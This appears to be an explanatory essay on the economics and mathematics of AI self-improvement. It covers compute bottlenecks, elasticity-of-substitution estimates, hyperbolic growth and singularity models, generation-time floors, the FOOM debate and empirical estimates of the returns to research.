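In the Jones model, more researchers always make progress faster, and better AI keeps adding researchers. But research also takes experiments, training data and human judgement. If these inputs can't replace one another, a loop that starts strongly may weaken once one of them runs short.

### Speeding up nine-tenths of the work

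Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 days of tasks that AI can do and 10 days of tasks that it can't. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, so research moves about five times as fast. If AI does its part 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if AI finished its part instantly, the other 10 days would remain, so research could never move more than ten times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

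The limit on the speedup depends on how much of the work AI can't do. If AI could do 99% of the work, research could go at most 100 times faster, and if the remaining share halved every year, the limit would double every year. But faster automation wouldn't help if researchers spent the remaining time waiting for experiments to finish on a fixed stock of chips.

### Which shortages put a cap on progress?

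The σ in Tadepalli's model of research tasks is an elasticity of substitution. Economists use the same measure for inputs such as staff and chips, and estimate it from how companies respond to price changes. If staff become 1% more expensive relative to chips, and companies then use 0.5% more chips per employee, σ is 0.5.

When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a given amount of computing power limits the speed of progress no matter how many AI researchers the laboratory adds. When σ is exactly 1, there is no such limit, but each doubling of labour speeds up research by less than a doubling. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of experiments.

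The maximum speed is very sensitive to σ as it approaches 1. If labour and computing power carry equal weight in the standard formula, the maximum is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the present speed. These are some of the values in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), converted to σ:

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Maximum speed-up on a fixed stock of chips |
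|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | no maximum |

One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital at about 0.7. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that a value this low in AI research would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

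A laboratory doesn't have to reach the maximum speed for acceleration to stop. In the faster example of the Jones model, λ was 0.6, β was 0.5 and the growth exponent p was 1.1. That calculation took no account of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what happens when they are included and computing power is fixed:

- If σ is above 1, p is still 1 + λ − β in the long run, or 1.1.
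- If σ is 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's share of research. With a share of one-third, p is 1 + 0.2 − 0.5, or 0.7.
- If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds nothing, so λ drops out and p falls to 1 − β, or 0.5.

In the last case, growth could accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as research went on. If they did, a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

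### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared computing power per employee with the cost of an employee relative to the cost of computing. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, the strength of this relationship gives σ.

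Their first version uses total research computing power as the input and gives a σ of 2.58. This would mean that researchers can easily replace computing power, so a shortage of chips wouldn't stop an explosion.

The second version, which uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

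The answers differ because computing became much cheaper while a full-size experiment became more expensive. The companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If the input is raw computing power, they were replacing staff with something that was getting cheaper. If the input is large experiments, they were spending more on something whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests that staff couldn't replace it.

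Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right, and their data can't show which one is. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction matters much less than the assumption that it stayed constant, because a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs they are comparing, never changes in their data. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research.

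The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted how they calculated computing prices, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. This puts it on the other side of the threshold, though they describe the results as qualitatively similar. In practice, a σ of 0.89 might not be much of an obstacle, since with equal weights it would still allow progress to become about 300 times as fast.

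### Working round scarce experiments

Forethought, a research organisation, expects AI researchers to find ways round a shortage of computing power. One of its arguments is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles even if σ is 0. In the example above, p would return to 1.1.

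A sceptic can reply that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. More efficient algorithms wouldn't let a laboratory run more of these, because it would use the same efficiency gain to train a more capable model. Forethought answers that small experiments may be enough, and that over the past decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power. Near-frontier experiments have therefore become scarcer without an obvious slowdown in progress. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but it doesn't show what would happen if the stock of chips were fixed, because total computing power and the number of researchers both grew enormously in that time.

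AI researchers might also get more out of each experiment by designing it better or stopping it as soon as it looks unpromising, or they could work on scaffolds that need little computing power to test. Studies of σ usually compare workplaces by the number of workers, not by how good the workers are. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the median. Their median guess was six times.

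The manufacturing estimates may also be a poor guide because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion could multiply AI labour by many thousands. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies gradually redesign their work around whatever is plentiful. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could make such changes in days or weeks.

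It concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that a shortage of computing power might not slow an explosion much until its later stages. But the formula implies that the shortage could matter more than this suggests. If labour grows a thousandfold, research becomes 32 times as fast when σ is 1, but only about 10 times as fast when σ is 0.83. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that efficiency gains equivalent to at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute could happen within a year without more hardware.

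Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are more doubtful about the case where σ is 1. They guess that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at leading laboratories and labour for one-third. This cuts their estimates of the returns to research, r, by a factor of three, and all of them fall below 1. Forethought thinks returns would be comfortably high enough at the same σ, so the two would disagree even if both accepted that there was no maximum speed.

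### Experiments on research itself

Past company data can't easily show what abundant labour would achieve with scarce chips, because companies have been adding both labour and chips. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how many useful improvements they find. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, laboratories could use fewer chips by experimenting on small models.

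Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version in which laboratories vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both would be cheaper still. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the inputs are complements.

Only a few companies can afford to run these experiments on algorithms at the scale of the largest AI models, and Ho and Whitfill accept that researchers might still fit the results to a flawed model. Some improvements also have to come one after another. In their example, even an infinite number of Alec Radfords couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

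### Improvements that need more chips to pay off

Computing power may limit the value of new algorithms as well as the search for them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) began with an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same score.

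Most of the improvements individually saved less than half the computing power. Together, they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced. This is less than the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because some of them overlap. Including published estimates for untested improvements still gave a total gain of less than 100 times at this small scale.

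They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to typical leading models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to Transformers made training 352 times as efficient. A better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more data contributed another factor of 3.7, also mostly at large scale. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the doublings in the estimated total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold.

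This creates a problem for growth models that treat algorithmic efficiency, A, as a single number. Suppose a laboratory trains the same kind of Transformer with more chips each year and discovers nothing new. Its algorithms appear to become more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but they show no improvement over last year's Transformer. In one of the paper's examples, efficiency growth for the same series of models is either 63% a year or zero, depending on the comparison.

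If the stock of chips stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop growing too. Laboratories would also find it harder to discover the next such algorithm, since it might look ordinary, or even worse than existing ones, in a small test. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability is

C = min(A, T)·T

where T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two quantities. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. An army of AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms in this world without producing a better model.

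A more hopeful explanation for the same findings is that companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected ever more chips and had little reason to look for anything else. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. We can't judge how successful they would be from a period when computing power grew about fourfold a year.

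The size of the effect is also uncertain. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. The study covers innovations only up to 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models. But the evidence that some algorithms gain more from scale than others is fairly strong, so past efficiency growth is a doubtful guide to what a software-only loop could achieve.

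### Running short of data

Some apparent algorithmic progress may come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most of it does. Removing poor text from a training set helps, but a laboratory can't get the same benefit twice. If most past gains came from better data, AI researchers would need to find new sources of data as well as new algorithms.

The supply of data can grow, however. AI systems can help design the exercises that later models learn from by trial and error, and laboratories can produce more of these exercises as needed. This works best where a computer can easily check the answers. A laboratory could therefore have plenty of data for programming and mathematics but too little for work whose quality takes months to judge.

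### A growth spurt

Even with enough chips and data, AI may be much better at improving some parts of training than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates and then slows.

Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Each time AI halves the cost of that step, the total falls, but by less than before:

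| Cost of first step | Cost of second step | Total | Gain in overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| 50 | 25 | 75 | 33% |
| 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 20% |
| 50 | 6.25 | 56.25 | 11% |

Overall efficiency can at most double, even if AI improves the second step faster and faster. At the start, the feedback could be strong enough that p exceeds 1, and someone who measured p then might predict an explosion. The rapid improvement would end as the first step came to use most of the resources, unless AI learned to improve that step too.

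A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves is nearly as good as it can be. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's potential, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs, which take many resources to test.

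They also point to tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains had roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Returns on spending on human researchers diminished much more slowly. We would expect this if agents quickly exhaust the easy improvements, although the agents' results came from a single run on a single problem.

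### Acceleration that stays in the laboratory

The feedback loop requires only that AI get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities affect whether algorithmic progress accelerates.

If efficiency grows by 50% a year and each 1% of efficiency adds 0.8% to broad capability, broad capability grows by about 40% a year. If efficiency growth then accelerates to 75% but each 1% adds only 0.4%, broad capability grows by just 30% a year, so progress in other work slows down even though AI research is speeding up.

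If AI systems became superhuman at optimising code but lacked the data to learn less well-defined jobs, mathematics and software might advance rapidly while most other work changed slowly. The gap might not last, because a narrow system could discover something of wider use, such as an algorithm that lets AI learn a new job from very few examples. Researchers could miss a narrow acceleration if they looked only at economic growth, or mistake it for a broad one if they looked only at coding tests.

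### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks AI is already improving itself, but with losses too large for a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay in his newsletter *Interconnects*, he expects these losses to grow as laboratories put more agents and computing power into research.

Lambert's first reason is that AI can automate only a narrow kind of research. Agents are good at improving a single score, but a model with a better score isn't always more useful, and the best researchers know how to make many ideas work together. He says that over 90% of the difficulty in the late stages of training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. When he was a doctoral student, there was great excitement about "AutoML", which was supposed to automate the design of models. It never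 changed his job, though he expects language models to achieve more.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running agents in parallel. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. AI managers could hand out the tasks instead, but he thinks they would soon run into the same problem. Agents based on similar models also tend to suggest similar solutions, so he expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time needed for experiments.

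People will also keep control of the money and chips, and will argue over how to divide them. Lambert considers this a smaller obstacle, but he doubts that any company would give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of computing power to use entirely on their own.

These are the judgements of someone who builds language models, not measurements, and some depend on AI continuing to lack good research intuition. Lambert doesn't expect progress to stop, and he thinks AI might soon be able to replace most remote workers. He predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, but doesn't specify a scale. If he means efficiency itself, a straight line implies a p of 0, lower than the 0.5 in the example where experiments are the bottleneck. But if he means a capability measure that works like a chess rating, efficiency could still be growing exponentially.

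## When is growth faster than exponential, and can it run to infinity?

Bottlenecks and diminishing returns both lower the growth exponent, p. If AI adds enough research labour to outweigh them, p stays above 1 and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. Under the growth equation, efficiency then becomes infinite at a finite date. The equation assumes that improvements feed back instantly, and infinite growth is much harder to get if each cycle of improvement takes time.

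### Where the infinity comes from

As with diminishing returns, the equation dA/dt = c·A^p is easiest to solve by following A^(1−p). When p is above 1, the exponent 1−p is negative, so this quantity shrinks as A grows. It shrinks at the constant speed (p−1)·c and therefore reaches zero after a finite time. If A starts at 1, the solution is

A(t) = 1/[1 − (p−1)·c·t]^(1/(p−1))

The square bracket reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, when

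t = 1/((p−1)·c)

Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and they call the date at which A becomes infinite a singularity. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) derives the same date for any starting level of capability. More chips bring the date closer, since doubling c halves the wait.

Adding up the doubling times gives the same answer. When p is 3/2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so if the first takes 12 months, infinitely many doublings take 41 months in total. In the faster example of the Jones model, p was 1.1, the first doubling took a year and a 1,000-fold rise took 7.5 years. The next 1,000-fold rise would take 3.7 years and the one after that 1.9, so A would become infinite after about 15 years.

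The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, shows that the singularity comes later as p falls towards 1. If c is 1 and t is in years, it comes after one year when p is 2, ten years when p is 1.1 and a hundred years when p is 1.01. The singularity disappears only when p is exactly 1. But when p is 1.01, growth looks almost exponential for a long time. After ten years, A has risen about 38,000-fold, compared with 22,000-fold under exponential growth, a difference that could easily be missed with rough measurements.

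### A model for part of the way

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real AI system to become infinitely capable. Exponential growth often describes the start of a process that later levels off, and the same could be true of hyperbolic growth. A hyperbolic model might fit only briefly, but capability could rise by many orders of magnitude in that time.

Human population is a real example. In 1960, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over nearly 2,000 years. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* gives their equation as the growth equation with an exponent of about 2. At that exponent, population doubles whenever the time left until it reaches infinity halves. The fitted curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. A plausible explanation is a feedback loop in which more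 people have more ideas, which can support more people. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size over the last million years.

*Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* describes the curve as extremely accurate for the years 1 to 1958. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used data up to 2023 and found that the curve fits a shorter period. In his analysis, population growth was exponential at first, then gradually accelerated, and became hyperbolic only around 1700.

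Population growth began to fall behind the hyperbolic curve around 1993 as birth rates declined, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). If the hyperbola had continued from 3 billion people in 1960, the population would have been about 12 billion in 2010, but it was about 7 billion. The equation described population growth well for centuries and correctly implied that the pattern had to end before 2026. It didn't show what would end the pattern or how the population would change afterwards.

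### Computers that design faster computers

Researchers in AI applied the same mathematics to computers decades ago. In Ord's simplified version of an argument by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, human researchers double computer speeds every two years. AIs running on those computers then take over the work. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next one takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on. Any number of doublings would be complete within four years.

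*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) makes slightly different assumptions. Computing costs initially halve every four years, and AI researchers join the human ones instead of replacing them. Costs fall at a rate proportional to the size of the combined community, and a fixed annual budget buys more AI researchers as they get cheaper.

How soon growth reaches infinity depends on that budget. If the yearly budget could buy, at starting prices, as much research capacity as the whole human computer science community, growth reaches infinity in less than five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Cutting the budget by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

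Solomonoff chose the middle case, with a budget of $10 million a year. He remarked that "infinity is a bit high" but thought the community could grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years. In his equations, the community reaches 100 times its original size only about six weeks before it becomes infinite, so the date of infinity is a good estimate of when the community reaches almost any very large size.

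He also warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold. The critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past price declines had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. Ord adds that there is a limit to how quickly factories can produce new generations of chips.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reaches a similar result by separating knowledge from speed. He assumes each unit of knowledge added multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. But if computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their own speed, knowledge and speed both become infinite at a finite date.

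In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky summarizes this idea by saying that Moore's law is exponential now, and that it would be very odd if it stayed exponential with the improving computers doing the research. He says he does not expect growth to become literally infinite.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the growth equation, any p above 1 leads to a singularity, so growth that is faster than exponential always becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this is a peculiarity of raising A to a power. Ord's counterexample is

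dA/dt = c·A·log A

The growth rate here is c·log A. Each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas in the growth equation with p above 1 each doubling multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor. The table compares this equation with p = 3/2, when A starts at 2 and its first doubling takes 12 months:

| Doubling | Months when p = 3/2 | Months under A·log A |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
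| 2nd | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| 3rd | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 10th | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 20th | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| All doublings together | 41 | no limit |

Under A·log A, each doubling takes less time than the last, but the times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. A has risen only about 800-fold by month 41, when growth with p = 3/2 becomes infinite. But doublings are shorter under A·log A than with p = 3/2 at first, so someone who saw only the first four might well pick the wrong process as the one heading for infinity.

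Growth like this could occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of A. According to Ord, the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation because it avoids a singularity. But small changes to the equation have large effects. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm produces a singularity, while even slightly diminishing returns eventually make growth slower than exponential. Ord considers the equation on its own little more than an interesting footnote.

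In his other example, a measure of intelligence, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, A grows roughly as e^(0.05·t²), where t is in months. A would rise about 1,300-fold in a year but would never reach a singularity, though someone using the growth equation might conclude that growth was hyperbolic. For A to become infinite by some date, the growth rate would also have to become infinite by then, and a rate that rises by ten points a month is finite at every date.

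### Improvements that arrive in steps

All these equations leave out the generation time. Ord compares a real feedback loop with a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to travel back to the microphone before the speaker can amplify it again. Steps that short are hard to hear, so a continuous model is good enough there, but the steps in AI research can take months or years.

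Suppose each generation takes six months and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million over two and a half years. In the corresponding continuous equation, with p equal to 2, A becomes infinite after six months, when it has only doubled in the stepwise version.

The stepwise version never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. This remains true if the gain per step grows or the steps get shorter, as long as the steps have some minimum length. The feedback delay in Burtsev's model limits the growth of a lead for much the same reason.

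Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In this example, the average doubling time falls from six months in the first step to about one month in the fourth, although every generation still takes six months. Growth is faster than exponential if the doubling time keeps falling, but it can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time falls too.

Ord's Singularity Theorem says that two conditions must both hold:

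- The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.
- The gains must add up without bound, so that A eventually passes any level.

Solomonoff's doublings meet both conditions. The generations take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 years in total, and computer speed doubles in each. The speed-up doesn't have to be exponential. Moravec found that the nth generation of machines only has to be n² times as fast as the first. If the first generation takes two years, the total is about 3.3 years. But if the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total is 2 + 1 + 2/3 + 1/2 + … years, which grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

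Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, generation times shrink as 1/n and each generation multiplies A by 2^A, but this never produces a singularity. In another, generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and A becomes infinite in finite time even though the nth generation adds only 1/n to it.

The theorem classifies processes by whether they reach infinity, which can be a poor guide to how they behave before then. Suppose the first generation takes a year in both examples and A starts at 1. The process without a singularity reaches a 620-digit number in just over two years. The process with a singularity takes about a century to become infinite, and after 40 years its gains total only about 50. Ord acknowledges that his classification depends on behaviour as quantities approach infinity, and that real processes may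 depart from the model long before that.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have considered AI systems that repeatedly shorten their own training, but they don't suggest that this could continue forever. If a training run took three months and each later run were 10% shorter, infinitely many runs would fit into 30 months. But the 44th run would take less than a day, and the infinitely many runs after it would have to fit into about nine days.

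If generation times have a floor and each generation improves A by the same percentage, Ord expects four phases:

1. A grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the loop gets shorter, so the growth rate rises and growth is faster than exponential.
3. The loop can't get any shorter, and A grows exponentially again, but at machine speed.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

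Solomonoff's example can show the effect of a floor on doubling time. Suppose making chips takes six months of each two-year doubling, and faster AI researchers can shorten only the other 18 months. The doublings then take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, and approach six. After four years, computer speed has doubled almost three times instead of infinitely many times.

The length of the floor makes an enormous difference:

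| Part of each doubling that can't be shortened | Doubling time in the long run | Years to rise 1,000-fold | Years to rise a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | falls to zero | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| One week | one week | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Six months | six months | 8 | 13 |
| All 24 months | 24 months | 20 | 40 |

With a floor of one week, growth eventually becomes exponential, but the million-fold rise takes only about four months longer than it would with a true singularity. If the ceiling were at a million times the starting level, this difference would matter little to people living through the growth. A floor of six months more than triples the time required.

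If each generation added a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed percentage, A would end up growing linearly in the third phase. Ord notes that growth might also stall well before a system reaches the best possible design, because the system becomes too large or complex to manage.

### Must self-improvement flatline or blow up?

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, published on 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving process should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for an explosive takeoff. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely. The next day, in *Hard Takeoff*, he wrote that a gentle takeoff would require "an exactly right law of diminishing returns", and he compared achieving this to flying through a keyhole.

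In the growth equation, exponential growth requires a p of exactly 1, but values close to 1 produce nearly exponential growth for a long time. If p is between 0.9 and 1.1, the doubling time at most halves or doubles while A rises 1,000-fold. Growth also doesn't flatline in the ordinary sense when p is below 1. In the slower example of the Jones model, with AI researchers and a p of 0.8, A still rose 1,000-fold in only 20 years. The keyhole is therefore wider than Yudkowsky suggests, though it is still narrow if p could be anything from 0 to 2.

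Ord's phases are a stronger reply. If each generation takes some minimum time and brings a steady percentage gain, growth eventually becomes exponential, however fast it was while the generations were getting shorter. This doesn't require a lucky balance between the speed of the loop and the difficulty of research. Yudkowsky's argument treats recursion as a set of equations that feed back into themselves, and leaves out the minimum time that each generation might take.

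But the steady percentage gain is an assumption, and Ord says only that it looks quite plausible. In the Jones model with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed generation time, the percentage gain stays constant only if the returns to research, r, are exactly 1. By the time A has risen 1,000-fold, the gain per generation has doubled in the faster example, where r is 1.2, and fallen to a quarter of its starting value in the slower example, where r is 0.75. Yudkowsky could reasonably say that his keyhole argument still applies, but to the gain per generation instead of the growth rate.

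Some processes would settle into exponential growth even if r is not exactly 1. If r is above 1 but each generation can improve A by no more than some maximum percentage, growth becomes exponential once it reaches that limit. If r is below 1 and the stock of chips keeps growing at a steady rate, efficiency also ends up growing at a steady rate. The second case relies on help from outside the loop. Yudkowsky's argument about pure recursion leaves out such help, but AI companies have had it so far.

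Exponential growth can still be extremely fast. In the comments on *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky restates his claim as a prediction that AI will miss the "human timescale keyhole", and so will seem either stuck or explosive to people. This version of the claim is about how long a doubling takes, so exponential growth could satisfy it if doublings took a few days.

Several commenters objected to the claim about timescales. One pointed out that the growth rate in an exponential equation can take any value, so there is no definite boundary between fast and slow. Another noted that Yudkowsky thinks a takeoff's path is too irregular to calculate, and asked how he could rule out one that lasts six months. Yudkowsky replied that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is harder than estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit Earth. The distinction is fair, but he still needs some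 idea of how likely different growth rates are.

Published durations, such as the three months or more that Chan and colleagues give for a full-size training run, are only a rough guide to those rates. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

If a whole generation took at least three months, the fastest pace would depend on how much A gained per generation. A gain of 20% would double A about every 11 months, and a gain of 100% every three months. Neither pace fits easily under "flatline" or "FOOM". A tenfold gain would double A in less than a month, much closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind.

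He might also reject a floor set by training runs, since he expects that an AI system could rewrite its own software or expand onto more machines. Ord doubts that the fastest loops, such as changes to a scaffold, can go far by themselves, because they cover only a tiny part of what makes an AI system better at research.

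## Which growth model do the measurements support?

Nobody can observe the growth exponent p directly, so researchers estimate it from the links in the feedback loop. Most estimates are of r, the returns to research, which has a threshold of 1 under full automation. A newer calculation by Cunningham and colleagues covers the loop as it works today, with people still doing much of the research.

The available numbers put r near 1 and today's loop below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. For now, they fit diminishing returns better than runaway growth. But several are so uncertain that a reasonable change to just one would reverse the result.

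### One chess engine, two answers

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and compare it with statistical models that allow for random setbacks and sudden jumps. Their most detailed software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine.

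They measure research effort on the chess engine Stockfish by the number of tests per day on its main testing platform. To measure efficiency, they convert Stockfish's Elo rating into computing power, counting every 99 points as a doubling of efficiency because doubling the engine's speed improves its play by about that much.

Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23% a year, so the naive method gives an r of 2.4. The statistical model gives 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a true value of 2.4 would be surprising, though a true value of 1 would not.

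The naive ratio works only if efficiency is growing at a steady rate that its inputs can sustain. With an r of 0.83, a 23% annual increase in testing would eventually support efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. If the statistical model is right, Stockfish was improving much faster than this long-run rate, so the naive ratio overestimates returns. Some of the progress came in a single jump in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

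Erdil and colleagues also reanalysed the US productivity data that Bloom and colleagues used. They found an r of about 0.25, close to the earlier estimate of 0.3. But the number of researchers and productivity rose together so smoothly that 67 years of data were equivalent to only about three independent observations for separating λ (the gain from adding researchers) from β (the rate at which ideas get harder to find). The data couldn't rule out a λ of 0, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference.

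The Stockfish data do better on this basic check, showing a statistically significant association between more testing and faster progress. But developers may run more tests when they already have promising ideas, in which case the testing would be partly a result of progress.

### Estimates for AI software

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate per field. They counted the people who had published papers on each subject and used a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it with data. They chose a wide starting range for r, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5.

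| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan within given constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. In reinforcement learning, efficiency here means needing fewer trials to learn a task, not necessarily less computing power.

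All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. That estimate depends on a rough inference. The abstract of a paper on SAT solvers reported that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware, so Erdil and colleagues assumed the algorithms had the same two-year doubling time as Moore's law. They also had only one growth rate per field, so they could not check whether the Jones model fits these fields.

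In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill apply the same method to language models and get a higher central estimate than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning. They distrust this estimate because a count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer's residual connections, which carry information past a layer of the network, owe a lot to work on computer vision.

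The choice of what to count can raise or lower the estimate of r. A new speciality can grow quickly from a handful of people, while the wider field that supplies many of its ideas grows more slowly. If researchers count only the speciality, they divide progress by a larger growth rate and get a lower r.

Ho and Whitfill therefore make a second estimate from OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, effort doubled about 1.7 times a year. Algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, or doubled about 1.6 times, so r is just under 1. This calculation omits research outside the company, which probably grew more slowly, so the true r could be higher. But their adjustment for scarce computing power would cut it to about a third.

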